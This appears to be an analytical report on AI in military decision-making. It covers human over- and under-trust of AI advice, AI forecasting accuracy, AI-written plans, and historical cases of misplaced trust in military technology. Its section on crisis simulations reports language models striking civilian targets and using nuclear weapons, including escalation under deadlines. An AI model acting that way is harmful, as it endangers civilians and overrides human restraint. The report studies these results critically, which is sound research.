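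The robot agreed or disagreed at random. Although it had told people that it could make mistakes and that the decision was theirs, 135 students reversed their identification in 58% of the cases where it disagreed, and 423 American adults online did so in 67%. In those cases, the students' accuracy fell from 72% to 54%, and the online group's from 65% to 41%. A humanlike appearance mattered little, since a plain machine that displayed its answer in a text box still changed people's minds 65% of the time.

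Some reversals were reasonable, because people were unsure of their memory, rating their confidence at about 55 out of 100, and it makes sense to defer to a partner who probably saw better. The online group rated the robot as more capable at the task than themselves. Their mistake was to believe this without evidence. They never learned whether they or the robot had been right, so they could not correct the belief during the task.

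A commander with a forecast is in a similar position, because forecasts are hard to check and feedback comes late. In the aircraft task, by contrast, the answer was on the screen, which may explain much of why people held to their answers more often. The rates are not directly comparable, though, because Holbrook and colleagues counted only disagreements. They also tested no soldiers, and they say their task does not resemble real military procedures for identifying targets.

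### Soldiers who discount the machine

By contrast, a much larger military study, *Black Box Warfare* (2026), found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, according to the abstract reprinted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). The study, published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July, included two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel and used a replica of a real AI targeting system.

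Shereshevsky (2026), one of the researchers, reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from an AI. The gap was widest when the strike would cause heavy collateral damage, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. He found no automation bias, and he criticises legal scholars for assuming that officers will approve whatever a machine recommends.

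This is good evidence against that assumption, but people can trust an AI less than a human and still trust it too much. Suppose that 50 of 100 proposed strikes deserve approval, and that officers approve 80 when a human proposes them and 65 when an AI does. The officers are more sceptical of the AI but still wrongly approve at least 15 of its strikes. Likewise, the disappearance of the gap shows that detail made people trust the AI as much as a human, but it doesn't show that either level of trust was correct.

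A smaller study found that AI advice made no detectable difference. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues showed short films to 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy. The trainees controlled a gun remotely and had to decide whether a stranger approaching their colleagues was a threat. Some films carried labels like those an AI would add to identify objects, and some of the labels were wrong. What the stranger was holding often affected whether the trainees decided correctly, but the labels, right or wrong, had no statistically significant effect.

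The trainees may have paid the labels so little attention because they could see the stranger for themselves, or because the researchers had warned them that labels might be wrong. With only 81 people, the study could also have missed a moderate effect. Dobos and colleagues say it would be hasty to conclude that such tools will have no influence in real operations.

### Advice on a question with no right answer

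The experiment closest to a commander's work concerned a moral choice. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 US military cadets spent three months in a command-and-control course, 41 with a robot adviser and 21 with a human one. They then had to trade soldiers' lives against civilians' lives in an imaginary war, using a five-step scale from saving all the civilians to saving all the soldiers.

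The adviser first recommended the choice with the fewest total deaths, which meant sacrificing civilians. About half the cadets changed their answer, 20 of the 41 with a robot adviser and 10 of the 21 with a human one. The adviser then recommended the opposite, protecting civilians, and 28 of those 30 changed their answer again.

These cadets changed their answers much more readily than the cadets at West Point, but the dilemma had no correct answer, so they can't be said to have been wrong to change. The study also had no group that answered again without advice, so some of the changes may have come from second thoughts. Still, it suggests that military training does not make people hard to sway on questions of judgement. It also suggests that the effect is not peculiar to machines, and a persuasive colonel might sway a planning staff as much as a planning system would.

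### What senior officers say they trust

Most of the cadets are many years away from planning a campaign. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, who are much closer to that work. Most were aged 36 to 55. In a conjoint experiment in October 2023, each officer read nine descriptions of a new military AI used in a large war and rated their trust in it. The features in the descriptions varied at random, so that Lushenko could work out how much each one affected trust.

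On a scale from 0 to 1, the officers' average trust was 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise. It was 0.68 when humans and the machine shared control and 0.59 when the machine was fully autonomous. Civilian deaths affected trust most, and it fell to 0.47 when they were highest. Trust did not differ significantly with which other countries had adopted the technology, so a rival's adoption did not seem to raise it.

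Lushenko concludes that officers do not defer to machines uncritically. Some may even lean towards algorithm aversion. One officer wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is." Another wanted accuracy above 95% from any strike system that had no human to hold accountable.

The officers stated how much they trusted the technology, but behaviour can differ from stated trust, as it did for the pilots who shut down an engine on a message they later called insufficient. The officers also read how precise the system was, how many people died and how much it helped the mission. A commander who has just received a forecast knows none of this for certain. Lushenko's subject is strategic decisions, but the survey covered a military technology used on the battlefield, not software that advises on whether or how to fight.

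### From aircraft to campaigns

The kind of task may matter more than whether the person is a soldier. Suppose a planning system makes six wrong forecasts. Officers who followed wrong advice at the West Point cadets' rate of 8.3% would act on an average of about 0.5 of them, compared with about one at the civilians' rate of 18.2% and between three and four at 60%, which is close to the rate at which Holbrook's participants gave way. Nobody knows which rate applies to forecasts of an enemy's plans, but judging these forecasts has more in common with the vanished-symbol task than with the aircraft task. The West Point result is therefore weak evidence that trained officers will catch a planning system's mistakes.

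In both tasks, people also gave their own answer before seeing the AI's, which acted as a safeguard. A planner who reads the forecast first, as can easily happen when software writes the first draft, has no earlier view to defend. Cadets who stuck with their own answer about an aircraft might have done worse if they had seen the AI's answer first.

The study by Kahn and colleagues also could not test for errors of omission. In the aircraft task, people who received no advice could not revise their answer, so the study could not show whether cadets relax when a system reports nothing. In the hypothetical case of the two forces, the West Point result is somewhat relevant to whether officers would wrongly follow a forecast of an attack in the north, but not to whether they would keep watching the south while the system reports nothing there.

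All these people also decided alone, whereas a staff works together on a campaign plan. Kahn and colleagues propose testing teams, as well as sergeants and mid-career and senior officers, who may be more or less prone to over-trust than cadets.

The caution soldiers and civilians showed seems to depend partly on visible harm. The Israeli personnel discounted the AI most when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage, and civilian deaths lowered the American officers' trust more than anything else. Holbrook's civilian participants were harder to persuade to abandon a judgement that the people below were civilians than a judgement that they were enemies. Moving a force from one front to another causes no immediate deaths, so officers who would hesitate to bomb a building on a machine's recommendation may not hesitate to leave the south undefended on the basis of a forecast.

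## How reliable are AI forecasts, plans and crisis advice in war?

AI systems now forecast about as well as the best humans on general questions about world events. Nobody has shown that they do as well at predicting an enemy's next move, which is harder and seldom tested. AI can write workable military plans within a minute once people have prepared the data. In simulated nuclear crises, language models have shown both restraint and a readiness to use nuclear weapons, depending partly on how researchers set up the simulation.

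### AI against the best human forecasters

The forecasting platform Metaculus runs tournaments in which AI systems and professional forecasters answer the same questions before anyone knows the outcome. In spring 2026, it compared the combined forecasts of ten leading AI systems with those of ten professionals on 99 questions. The AI team scored 1.25 points per question below the professionals, a gap small enough to be due to chance. A year earlier, the gap had been 20 points. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the gap had narrowed to 0.26 points by summer 2026, though four of the ten professionals still outscored every individual AI system.

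In 2026, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). Some sceptics have changed their minds. De Neufville had written that language models could not compete with the best humans on social and political questions. A year later, in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he thinks they are close, although he works with an AI forecasting company.

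The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* makes a similar case using the institute's own benchmark. Superforecasters are people with an exceptional record in forecasting contests, and several AI systems' scores are now statistically indistinguishable from theirs. But the superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024, so the institute must extrapolate to compare them with today's AI. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* also objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone, although they do better in teams. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the answer. Metaculus avoids relying on old forecasts by having its professionals answer the same new questions as the AI.

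It is less clear how far these results apply to war. Typical questions, according to Metaculus, include Tesla's quarterly deliveries and a possible stock-market filing by OpenAI. Geopolitics is one of 17 categories, and Metaculus published no separate score for it. Good Judgment complains that ForecastBench also has few of the novel geopolitical questions that decision-makers ask.

AI systems in these contests also get help that a military staff may not have. ForecastBench shows some systems the current price on a prediction market, where people bet on events, and that price is itself a good forecast. Good Judgment points out that the forecasts of one older model, GPT-4.5, correlated almost perfectly with those prices (0.994). *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis, found that none of 527 forecasters on ForecastBench had reliably beaten the price they were given. The 527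 include the superforecasters, so this failure is not specific to AI. A commander trying to predict whether the enemy is about to attack in the north or the south will have no market price to use.

Forecasting systems also depend heavily on searching the news. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a synthesis of Metaculus's analyses and other research, reports that one system's error score was 3.6 times as bad when researchers removed its search tool. A military system might have secret intelligence instead, but public tournaments cannot show whether that intelligence would be better than the news or sparse and misleading.

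### What a stated 95% is worth

Suppose a system makes 100 forecasts at 95% confidence, and 80 come true. Forecasters often score such a record with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting an event that happens as 1 and one that does not as 0. Lower scores are better. This system scores

(80 × 0.05² + 20 × 0.95²) / 100 = 0.1825.

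If it had honestly said 80% each time, it would have scored

(80 × 0.20² + 20 × 0.80²) / 100 = 0.16.

The difference, 0.0225, is the square of 0.15, the amount by which the system overstated its confidence. It is larger than the 0.017 gap between superforecasters and the best AI systems in late 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*. A commander who relies on the system's stated confidence plans for five failures in 100 and gets 20.

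A good overall score can hide this fault. If the same 100 forecasts are mixed with 900 well-calibrated ones on routine matters, the overconfidence worsens the overall score by only 0.00225. A staff should check separately how often the system's most confident forecasts come true, since those are most likely to lead commanders to move troops.

There is some evidence that AI systems' stated probabilities have been inaccurate. *AI forecasting in 2026* describes how Metaculus recalibrated earlier systems by adjusting their probabilities to fit their past record, which improved their Brier scores on yes-or-no questions by an average of 0.016. If the whole gain came from correcting an error of the same size in every forecast, that error was about 13 percentage points (the square root of 0.016). Newer systems may well be better calibrated, and many developers now make this adjustment themselves.

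Among prize-winning developers in Metaculus's autumn 2025 tournament, those who capped their systems' confidence tended to score higher. This is probably because one near-certain forecast based on a misread question or outdated news story can erase a season's gains. Developers reported that some systems mistook open questions for settled ones and answered with near-certainty.

Recalibrating a system is easy when it has answered hundreds of questions with known outcomes. But a military staff facing one enemy has no such record, and an adjustment based on questions about car sales may not work for forecasts of an attack.

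### Predicting where violence will occur

Researchers also forecast conflict with statistical models trained on records of past violence. One of the best known, VIEWS (the Violence & Impacts Early-Warning System), predicts deaths in small squares on a map. *Next-Generation Conflict Forecasting* (2025) compares the 2020 version of VIEWS and a newer model, HydraNet, with a simple forecast that nothing will change. Both models did much better than that forecast on most measures, but not clearly better on the Brier score.

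A forecast of no change can get a good Brier score because most places are peaceful most of the time. If violence breaks out in one square in 100, a forecast of zero everywhere scores 0.01, where 0 is perfect, but misses every outbreak. It would be useless as a warning, as would a planning system that always displays the base rate.

HydraNet, which used only the location and timing of past violence, outperformed VIEWS on the main measure, even though VIEWS also used political and economic data. Past violence is evidently a strong guide to future violence. That is useful to an aid agency deciding where to send supplies, but less useful to a commander who wants to know whether fighting will break out on a quiet front.

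*The geometry of conflict* (2026) gives an example from the Kenya–Somalia border in the first half of 2023. VIEWS predicted more than seven deaths in each of 19 squares, but only seven squares had that many, so at least 12 of the 19 predictions were wrong. The forecast looked like a blurred copy of the previous year's deaths. A newer model, ShapeFinder, predicted more than seven deaths in eight squares. The example is meant to show ShapeFinder's advantage, so VIEWS may usually do better than this.

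### Forecasting the 2026 Middle East war

Li, Li and Zhou (2026) ran a more direct test in *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*. They asked five language models about the war between Iran and the United States and Israel, which began on 28 February 2026. The war started after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have learned what happened from that data. The researchers chose 11 moments between 27 February and 6 March, gave the models news published before each one, and asked 42 questions, such as whether Iran would try to disrupt shipping through the Strait of Hormuz. The models replied with an analysis and a probability.

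The researchers scored each answer as 1 minus the gap between the stated probability and the outcome. The models averaged 0.72, while answering 50% to everything would have scored 0.50. They did best on economic questions, at 0.79, and worst on the war's spread and on politics, both at 0.67. After nine countries were involved, the researchers asked the models whether the war would expand further, whether several countries would start ground operations, and whether Iran would step up its support for Hezbollah. On those questions the average fell to 0.55, and two of the five models scored below 0.50.

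Li and colleagues call this score "calibration consistency", but it rewards overconfidence. If an event has a 70% chance of happening, a model that answers 70% will score 0.58 on average, while a model that answers 100% will score 0.70. The Brier score ranks them the other way round, with an average error of 0.21 for the 70% answer and 0.30 for the 100% answer. Li and colleagues acknowledge that assertive answers can inflate a model's score, and they treat the numbers as secondary to the models' reasoning. The 42 questions also cover little more than one week of one war, so a single misreading could make several answers wrong.

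A model's forecast can depend heavily on how the question is worded. On 27 February, the day before the strikes, all five models treated an attack as imminent when asked whether the United States was likely to strike Iran. When asked separately whether it might prefer sanctions or diplomacy, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash gave that a fairly high probability because mediators had reported progress in talks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still rated diplomacy as unlikely because of the military build-up. An officer who asked GPT-5.4 only the second question would have been less worried than one who asked only the first.

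A staff can quickly test for this weakness by asking the same question in opposite forms. If a system gives a 70% chance that the enemy will attack this week and a 60% chance that it will hold back, at least one answer is wrong, because the two should add up to 100%. Answers that pass this test may still be wrong.

The models' estimates of how long the war would last also changed. Before the strikes, all of them predicted a fairly quick and clean resolution. By 6 March, they generally predicted a fragile pause after four to eight weeks and a lasting settlement only after months or years. Revising a forecast when the facts change is good practice, but a government uses the first estimate to decide whether to start a war, before fighting has provided any evidence.

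### Why an enemy is harder to predict

Forecasters have few comparable cases to learn from in war, and a short track record is weak evidence of their accuracy. Even after 99 questions, the spring 2026 Metaculus results were compatible with anything from a clear win for the professionals to a modest win for the AI.

A forecaster who is accurate in general can still be consistently wrong about one subject, so success in other fields does not show that AI forecasts about war are reliable. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, points out that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress year after year. In summer 2026 they gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the famous Millennium Problems in mathematics by the end of the year, and AI solved one. Years of errors in the same direction are stronger evidence of bias than this single miss, since events given a 5%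 chance should happen one time in 20.

Deception makes AI forecasts even less reliable, because an enemy can fake the evidence behind them. Suppose the enemy is equally likely to attack in the north or the south. In past wars, supply trucks moved north before 90% of northern attacks and 10% of southern ones. Seeing the trucks should then raise the probability of a northern attack from 50% to 90%. But suppose the enemy has learned that the system relies on truck movements and now stages them before half of its southern attacks. Trucks will then precede 55% of southern attacks, and seeing them should raise the probability of a northern attack to only 62%. A system trained on the past wars will still display 90%.

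An enemy can also adapt without deceiving anyone. Suppose the commander can defend one of two equally valuable fronts and the enemy can attack one. If the enemy can tell which front the commander will defend, it will attack the other. The enemy can best avoid being predicted by tossing a coin, because then no forecaster can be right more than half the time, however much data it has. Few real enemies can choose so freely, because roads, fuel, weather and habit make some attacks much more likely than others, and a system can learn those limits. But an enemy who knows that a system uses its habits to predict its attacks has a reason to change those habits.

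### Forecasts that depend on the commander's own move

To choose a course of action, planners mostly need conditional forecasts, which predict what will happen if someone takes a particular action. "Will the enemy attack in the south?" is an ordinary forecasting question, while "If we move the southern force north, will the enemy attack in the south?" is a conditional one.

Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems around late 2025 and found that they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts he spoke to expected gradual improvement but thought AI was still behind the best human forecasters on conditional questions in November 2026. The contests in which AI has caught up with those forecasters are therefore a poor guide to how well it can compare courses of action.

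Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead a planner, because it may not show what an action causes. Suppose a staff has records of 100 weeks on one front, 20 of which showed signs of danger. It reinforced the front in 16 of the dangerous weeks, and the enemy attacked in eight of them (50%). It did not reinforce in the other four, and the enemy attacked in three (75%). The enemy never attacked in the 80 calm weeks, four of which also had reinforcement. Overall, the enemy attacked in 40% of the weeks with reinforcement (8 of 20) and about 4% of the weeks without it (3 of 80).

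A system trained only on those totals would wrongly forecast that reinforcing the front makes an attack ten times as likely. During dangerous weeks, the chance of attack was 50% with reinforcement and 75% without it. The system can avoid this mistake if its data include which weeks were dangerous, but commanders often act on a hunch or a private report that is never recorded there.

Causal forecasts are hard to test because nobody can rerun real events with a different decision. The Forecasting Research Institute is trying to solve this problem with *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and play on. This should show whether AI can tell a cause from a coincidence, although the game is much simpler than a war.

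### Prediction and judgement

Avi Goldfarb and Jon Lindsay, who study the economics of AI and military technology, argue in *Prediction and Judgment* (*International Security*, 2022) that a commander with a perfect forecast would still have to decide what to do. They define prediction as filling in missing information, such as where the enemy will attack, and judgement as deciding which outcomes matter and how much, such as whether losing a southern town would be worse than losing a northern air base. They argue that AI works best where data are good and goals are clear. In war, the data are often poor and the goals unclear, so they expect AI to make human judgement more important.

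The results from the Middle East war partly support the argument about data. The models did better on energy prices and shipping, where causes and effects are fairly regular, than on alliances and leaders' intentions. But the forecasting tournaments suggest that AI is improving quickly on questions about world events in general, so this gap may shrink.

Prediction was easier to separate from judgement when AI mostly classified images and produced scores. Today's language models also recommend actions, and any recommendation involves a judgement about what matters, even if nobody states it. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) ran 90 crisis simulations with three models as national decision-makers. All three chose to strike civilian targets, but at very different rates. LLaMA-3.1 averaged 3.47 such strikes per simulation, while Gemini-2.5 averaged 0.90. The models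 also accepted more harm to civilians as the crises went on.

Drinkall concludes that choosing a model amounts to choosing a level of legal and moral risk. He tested public versions of models that are now old, without any military adaptation, so the rates he found are weak evidence about current systems. But his conclusion does not depend on those rates, because if two models weigh civilian lives differently, the official who picks one has already made part of the commander's judgement, perhaps without realising it.

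Goldfarb and Lindsay's distinction between prediction and judgement is still a good description of what a decision requires. Better forecasts will not remove the need for judgement, because no amount of data about the enemy can show how many soldiers' lives a town is worth. But the distinction no longer separates the machine's work from the human's, because software will now offer an answer to that question too.

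### Plans in under a minute

The 2025 trial at Nellis Air Force Base is the best evidence that AI can write military plans. According to Richards and Arrington, the AI system produced courses of action in less than a minute, and 97% were rated viable and tactically valid. Human planners took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their courses of action received the same rating.

The human failure rate matters as much as the machine's. If more than half of the plans that people wrote in 19 minutes were not viable, a staff that refused this kind of help out of distrust could be showing algorithm aversion. A program that can check every option against fuel and aircraft numbers has an advantage over tired planners using a spreadsheet.

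But Richards and Arrington point out that the comparison has limits. The 97% came from a single vendor, which had cleaned up the spreadsheets, put the data into a consistent form and translated the written material before the software started. If this preparation took four hours, for instance, the first plan would take four hours and a minute. Later plans based on the same data would take only a minute each, so the system would save the most time when a staff replans repeatedly. In war, though, reports arrive late, contradict one another and go out of date, and somebody has to keep preparing them.

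The trial also lasted only two weeks. One operator called the machine's output an "80 percent solution" that experienced planners still had to finish. This is compatible with a 97% viability score, because a plan can have enough fuel and the right aircraft and still be poor, for example if it sends the aircraft along a route the enemy expects.

A viable plan can also rest on a wrong forecast. Suppose 97% of a system's plans prove viable in a trial, and all of them assume a northern attack that has a 70% chance of happening. If a plan's viability is independent of whether the attack happens, a given plan has about a 68% chance of being viable and fitting what the enemy does. A commander who remembers only the 97% would badly overrate the plan.

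Writing many plans quickly can also make a commander overconfident through a statistical effect called the optimizer's curse. When a staff picks the plan with the highest estimated chance of success, it tends to pick one that the system has overestimated. Suppose every plan has a true 60% chance of success, and the system's estimates vary randomly around that figure with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The highest estimate among three plans will average about 68%, and the highest among 20 will average about 79%, because a larger set of estimates is more likely to include a large overestimate.

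Writing more plans is worthwhile because plans differ in quality, and a longer list will usually contain some better ones. But the estimated chance of success for the top-rated plan will probably be too high, and the overestimate grows with the number of plans and the size of the AI system's errors. A staff that once compared three courses of action and now compares 20 should trust the top estimate less than before, even if the system is no less accurate.

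### Language models in nuclear crises

Researchers have also tested how language models behave when they make a government's decisions in a crisis. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues found that several models tended to escalate in simplified conflict scenarios, and Lamparth and colleagues found that models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. Developers have since replaced those models several times.

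In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran a much more elaborate test with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played the leader of a nuclear-armed superpower in a series of crises, against the other models and against a copy of itself. The 21 games lasted 329 turns in total. On every turn, both players assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. They chose at the same time, from options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

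League and Dawson (2026) report in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* that tactical nuclear weapons, meant for use on or near a battlefield, appeared in 95% of these games, which would be 20 of the 21. Large-scale nuclear attack was rare. Payne found that threats more often led the opponent to escalate than to comply, and that no model chose to accommodate the opponent or withdraw, though models sometimes reduced the level of violence.

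Some features of the game may have encouraged this. Payne included random accidents that occasionally replaced a player's choice with a more escalatory one. The opponent saw the action but did not know it was an accident. Such accidents also happen in real crises, but the game included none that replaced a choice with a milder one.

Deadlines also changed the models' behaviour. Claude won every game without a deadline but only a third of those with one. GPT-5.2 won no games without a deadline and three-quarters of those with one. Payne describes one model that seemed passive in open-ended games but was willing to launch a strategic nuclear attack when it faced defeat at a deadline. A staff that tested a model only in a slow-moving exercise could therefore misjudge how it would behave in an urgent crisis.

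League and Dawson expected similar escalation in their own game, in which AI players ran two nuclear-armed countries, Red and Blue, with a long-standing border dispute. In the first version, the players set their own goals. They made some demonstrations with nuclear weapons but avoided war. In the second version, Red received new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again found ways out of the crisis, this time without demonstrations. In the third, League and Dawson told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

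League and Dawson suggest that escalation may result from a game's objectives rather than from a tendency built into the models. Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, whom League and Dawson quote, argue instead that the text used to train language models is "heavily skewed toward coercive strategies" and contains comparatively little reasoning about de-escalation. A model asked to handle a nuclear crisis would then reproduce what strategists have mostly written about.

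League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and say they cannot tell which explanation is right. Still, if they ran one version three times, the chance of seeing no nuclear use would be only about one in 8,000 at Payne's rate of 95%, so that rate does not seem to hold for every kind of game. But three peaceful runs would also be compatible with a true rate as high as 63%, so they would not show that the models are safe.

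Training text alone cannot easily explain why the players behaved so differently when Red's goal changed. But it could help explain why a player told to win chose nuclear weapons over a bargain, so both explanations may be partly right. League and Dawson's game also differed from Payne's in that its players described their moves freely instead of choosing from a list. A list that includes many kinds of nuclear attack may suggest them to a player who would not otherwise have considered them.

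Researchers could separate these causes by running the same models many times, with and without a goal of winning and with and without a list of options. They could test Panda and Reddie's explanation by giving some models extra training on successful de-escalation. They would also need human players in the same games, because people told to win a wargame may escalate too, particularly as they know nobody will die. League and Dawson observe that wargames in general push players towards action.

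### Players are not advisers

In all these games, the models made the decisions and no human could overrule them. A military staff would use a model as an adviser, and the games do not show how a commander would respond to its advice. Experiments on soldiers have had mixed results. Those in *Black Box Warfare* distrusted the AI, while many of Tossell's cadets readily deferred to it. Commanders might immediately reject a model's proposal to use nuclear weapons, or might come to see a smaller attack as moderate by comparison.

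Researchers could test whether a model's advice affects escalation by putting officers through the same crisis with advice from a model, advice from a human, or no advice, and comparing how often each group escalated. They would also have to ask the model for what a military staff usually requests, which is a set of options with their risks. A model that escalates when it plays a side in a wargame might still describe ways out of a crisis well when asked.

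The games are more directly relevant when a staff uses a model to play the enemy. Drinkall describes Thunderforge, a Pentagon project begun in 2025 with Scale AI, Microsoft and Anduril, meant to draft plans and simulate courses of action automatically. A simulated enemy in such a system needs instructions, and League and Dawson's results suggest that one sentence about its goal can determine whether it backs down or escalates. For example, a commander may see that a plan succeeded in 80 of 100 simulations without knowing that a different sentence might have cut the figure to 30.

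## Has trust in technology led to military mistakes before?

Armed forces have made serious mistakes by trusting technology, though rarely by just obeying a machine. In Vietnam, commanders trusted totals that a computer had compiled from advisers' rough judgements. In Iraq in 2003, Patriot missile crews trusted an automatic classification and shot down two allied aircraft. In 1988, by contrast, the crew of an American cruiser killed 290 civilians after misreading correct data from their system.

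A useful comparison of such cases covers what the system reported, who believed it, what happened next, and whether a sceptic with the same information would have acted differently.

### Grading the hamlets of South Vietnam

In January 1967 the US mission in Vietnam introduced the Hamlet Evaluation System to measure pacification, the effort to bring the countryside under the South Vietnamese government's control. Every month, more than 250 American advisers graded the hamlets in their districts from A (best) to E (worst) on 18 indicators, such as enemy activity, health and education. A computer in Saigon turned the grades into a score for each hamlet and national totals.

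According to Daddis's *No Sure Victory* (2009), a history based on military archives, the average adviser covered 37 hamlets, which meant giving 666 grades a month. One observer at the time estimated that 99% of the Army's advisers lacked the language and cultural knowledge to tell what was happening in their own districts. The system still produced about 90,000 pages of reports a month.

The Army commissioned a test of the advisers' grades. For *Hamlet Evaluation System Study* (Pool, Fowler and colleagues, 1968), Vietnamese interviewers questioned 543 villagers and 66 hamlet officials in 106 hamlets. The researchers converted the answers into grades, added their own, and compared both sets with the advisers' grades using correlations, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relationship.

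| Whose grades | Correlation with the advisers' grades |
|---|---|
| Villagers, overall | 0.07 |
| Hamlet chiefs, overall | 0.35 |
| Researchers, overall | 0.23 |
| Hamlet chiefs, security only | 0.53 |
| Researchers, security only | 0.53 |
| Hamlet chiefs, development only | 0.30 |
| Researchers, development only | 0.14 |

Pool and colleagues judged the system "basically sound" for following trends in a district or the whole country, but thought some of its indicators questionable for judging a single hamlet. They reasonably defended the low correlations on the grounds that two imperfect ratings of the same hamlet agree with each other less than either agrees with the truth. If each set of grades had a reliability of 0.6, where 1 means that repeated ratings would match perfectly, the correction is to divide the correlations by 0.6. This gives 0.58 for the hamlet chiefs but only 0.12 for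 the villagers, whose support the programme was trying to win.

The villagers' figure has other weaknesses. The villagers could comment on only 16 of the 35 topics the system covered, and the interviewers could not safely enter hamlets in the two worst categories, where the enemy was strongest. Leaving those hamlets out narrowed the range of grades, which tends to lower a correlation, and meant that nobody tested the two worst grades.

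Daddis writes that the US command gave the scores to the press before confirming them, and in late 1967 President Johnson's administration used similar figures in a campaign to persuade Americans that the war was going well. Some senior people knew it was going less well than reported. General William Westmoreland, who led the command, noted in his journal in May 1967 that reports again seemed distorted "on the optimistic side".

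Advisers had reason to avoid reporting bad news. One lieutenant lowered his hamlets' security grades after the enemy destroyed a South Vietnamese platoon nearby, and several colonels summoned him to explain himself. After a similar experience, another officer said "it may be a long time in hell before I downgrade another hamlet".

Pool and colleagues interviewed advisers anonymously in 40 districts and found no evidence that the advisers were inflating grades. The advisers were more optimistic than other raters about development, but perhaps slightly more pessimistic about security, and their grades did not drift upwards during their tours. Both accounts could be right, because pressure against downgrading can hold a grade steady while a hamlet gets worse, and checking for rising grades would not detect that.

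Averaging grades from thousands of hamlets does not remove errors that the advisers share. If 10,000 grades each contain a random error of about one grade, the errors mostly cancel, and the national average is off by only about 0.01. But if every adviser also grades 0.3 too high, the average is 0.3 too high however many hamlets it includes, even though it may look very precise.

Traas (2017) writes in *Turning Point 1967–1968*, an official Army history, that the United States appeared to be making slow but steady gains in October 1967. By then North Vietnam's leaders were planning to take the war into the big cities, which they did in the Tet Offensive of early 1968. The hamlet scores measured control of villages and did not forecast enemy plans, so they did not cause the surprise. But officials had cited them as evidence of progress, which probably made the shock to American opinion worse.

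There was enough information to doubt the scores in time. In a CBS survey in March 1967, 48% of South Vietnamese respondents said their lives were worse than a year before. Clark Clifford, an adviser to President Johnson, visited the region that summer and received Westmoreland's list of achievements. He told Johnson he could not see how continuing at the same level would bring them any closer to their goal.

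CNA, a research organisation that works for the US military, later called the Vietnam measures "highly unreliable". Yet three-quarters of the American generals surveyed after the war said the hamlet system had weaknesses but was about as good as anyone could devise. If they were right, a better computer would not have helped, and the command's mistake was expressing so much confidence in the scores.

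### Sensors on the Ho Chi Minh Trail

Igloo White, a system for finding trucks in Laos, relied much more on machines. North Vietnam supplied its forces in the South along the jungle roads of the Ho Chi Minh Trail. From late 1967, US aircraft dropped sensors along the trail to detect sound or ground vibrations. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Igloo White* (2004) puts the number of sensors at about 20,000. Other aircraft relayed the signals to a centre in Thailand, where analysts tracked convoys with the help of two of the most powerful computers then available. Strike aircraft could sometimes arrive within five minutes.

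This cost slightly more than $2 billion to set up and about $200 million a year to run, according to *The War against Trucks* (Nalty, 2005), an official Air Force history. In 1971 an Air Force officer told a military journal that the enemy, who used to have darkness and trees to hide in, now "has nothing."

The Air Force claimed to have destroyed or damaged 46,000 trucks in four dry seasons. It claimed about 20,000 of these in 1970–71 alone, far more than the US embassy believed existed in all of North Vietnam. Most officials took about 30% off such claims, and the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency took 75% off pilots' reports. Applied to the full total, the first discount leaves about 32,000 trucks and the second leaves 11,500. A commander could choose between estimates that differed almost threefold, and the discounts were largely guesses.

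The historian Eduard Mark, quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine, partly defends the claims because he found that they roughly matched the number of trucks North Vietnam imported. But imports can rise for reasons other than replacing losses. Nalty points out that North Vietnam's total imports almost tripled in 1971, an increase far larger than it needed to replace losses on the trail, and that it was preparing to invade the South.

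It is also unclear how much the sensors contributed. The published figures do not show how many of the trucks the sensors found, and the most effective aircraft, the AC-130 gunships, mostly located their own targets. Air Force general Alton Slay doubted anyone could prove that one method of using sensor data to bomb convoys at night had "killed a single truck".

Planners could have learned little about the war in the South even from an exact count. Thomas Thayer, who analysed the war for the Pentagon, suggested that only about 5% of North Vietnam's imported cargo started down the trail and that more than two-thirds of this reached the battlefield. On those figures, the bombing stopped at most about 1.7% of imports, which the North could replace by sending a little more. Colonel Herman Gilster, an Air Force analyst, was more positive about the bombing, arguing that deliveries fell sharply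 after 1970 and that North Vietnam may have invaded when it did because its stocks in the South were running low.

The clearest mistake was one of omission, because sensors could only detect traffic on roads the Americans already knew about. The Ho Chi Minh Trail may have included 12,000 miles of roads and paths, and the North Vietnamese were adding a mile or two of road a day. In 1972 their tanks reached South Vietnam without any sensor detecting them. The North Vietnamese also fooled sensors, for example by playing recordings of trucks.

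A sceptic would have treated every road without a sensor as unknown. That might have led commanders to keep more reserves near the border, though they still would not have known where the tanks were.

### Patriot in 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Army Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. Patriot is an air-defence system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar, classifies them and can fire without human input. In its semi-automatic mode, it identifies threats and a person decides whether to fire.

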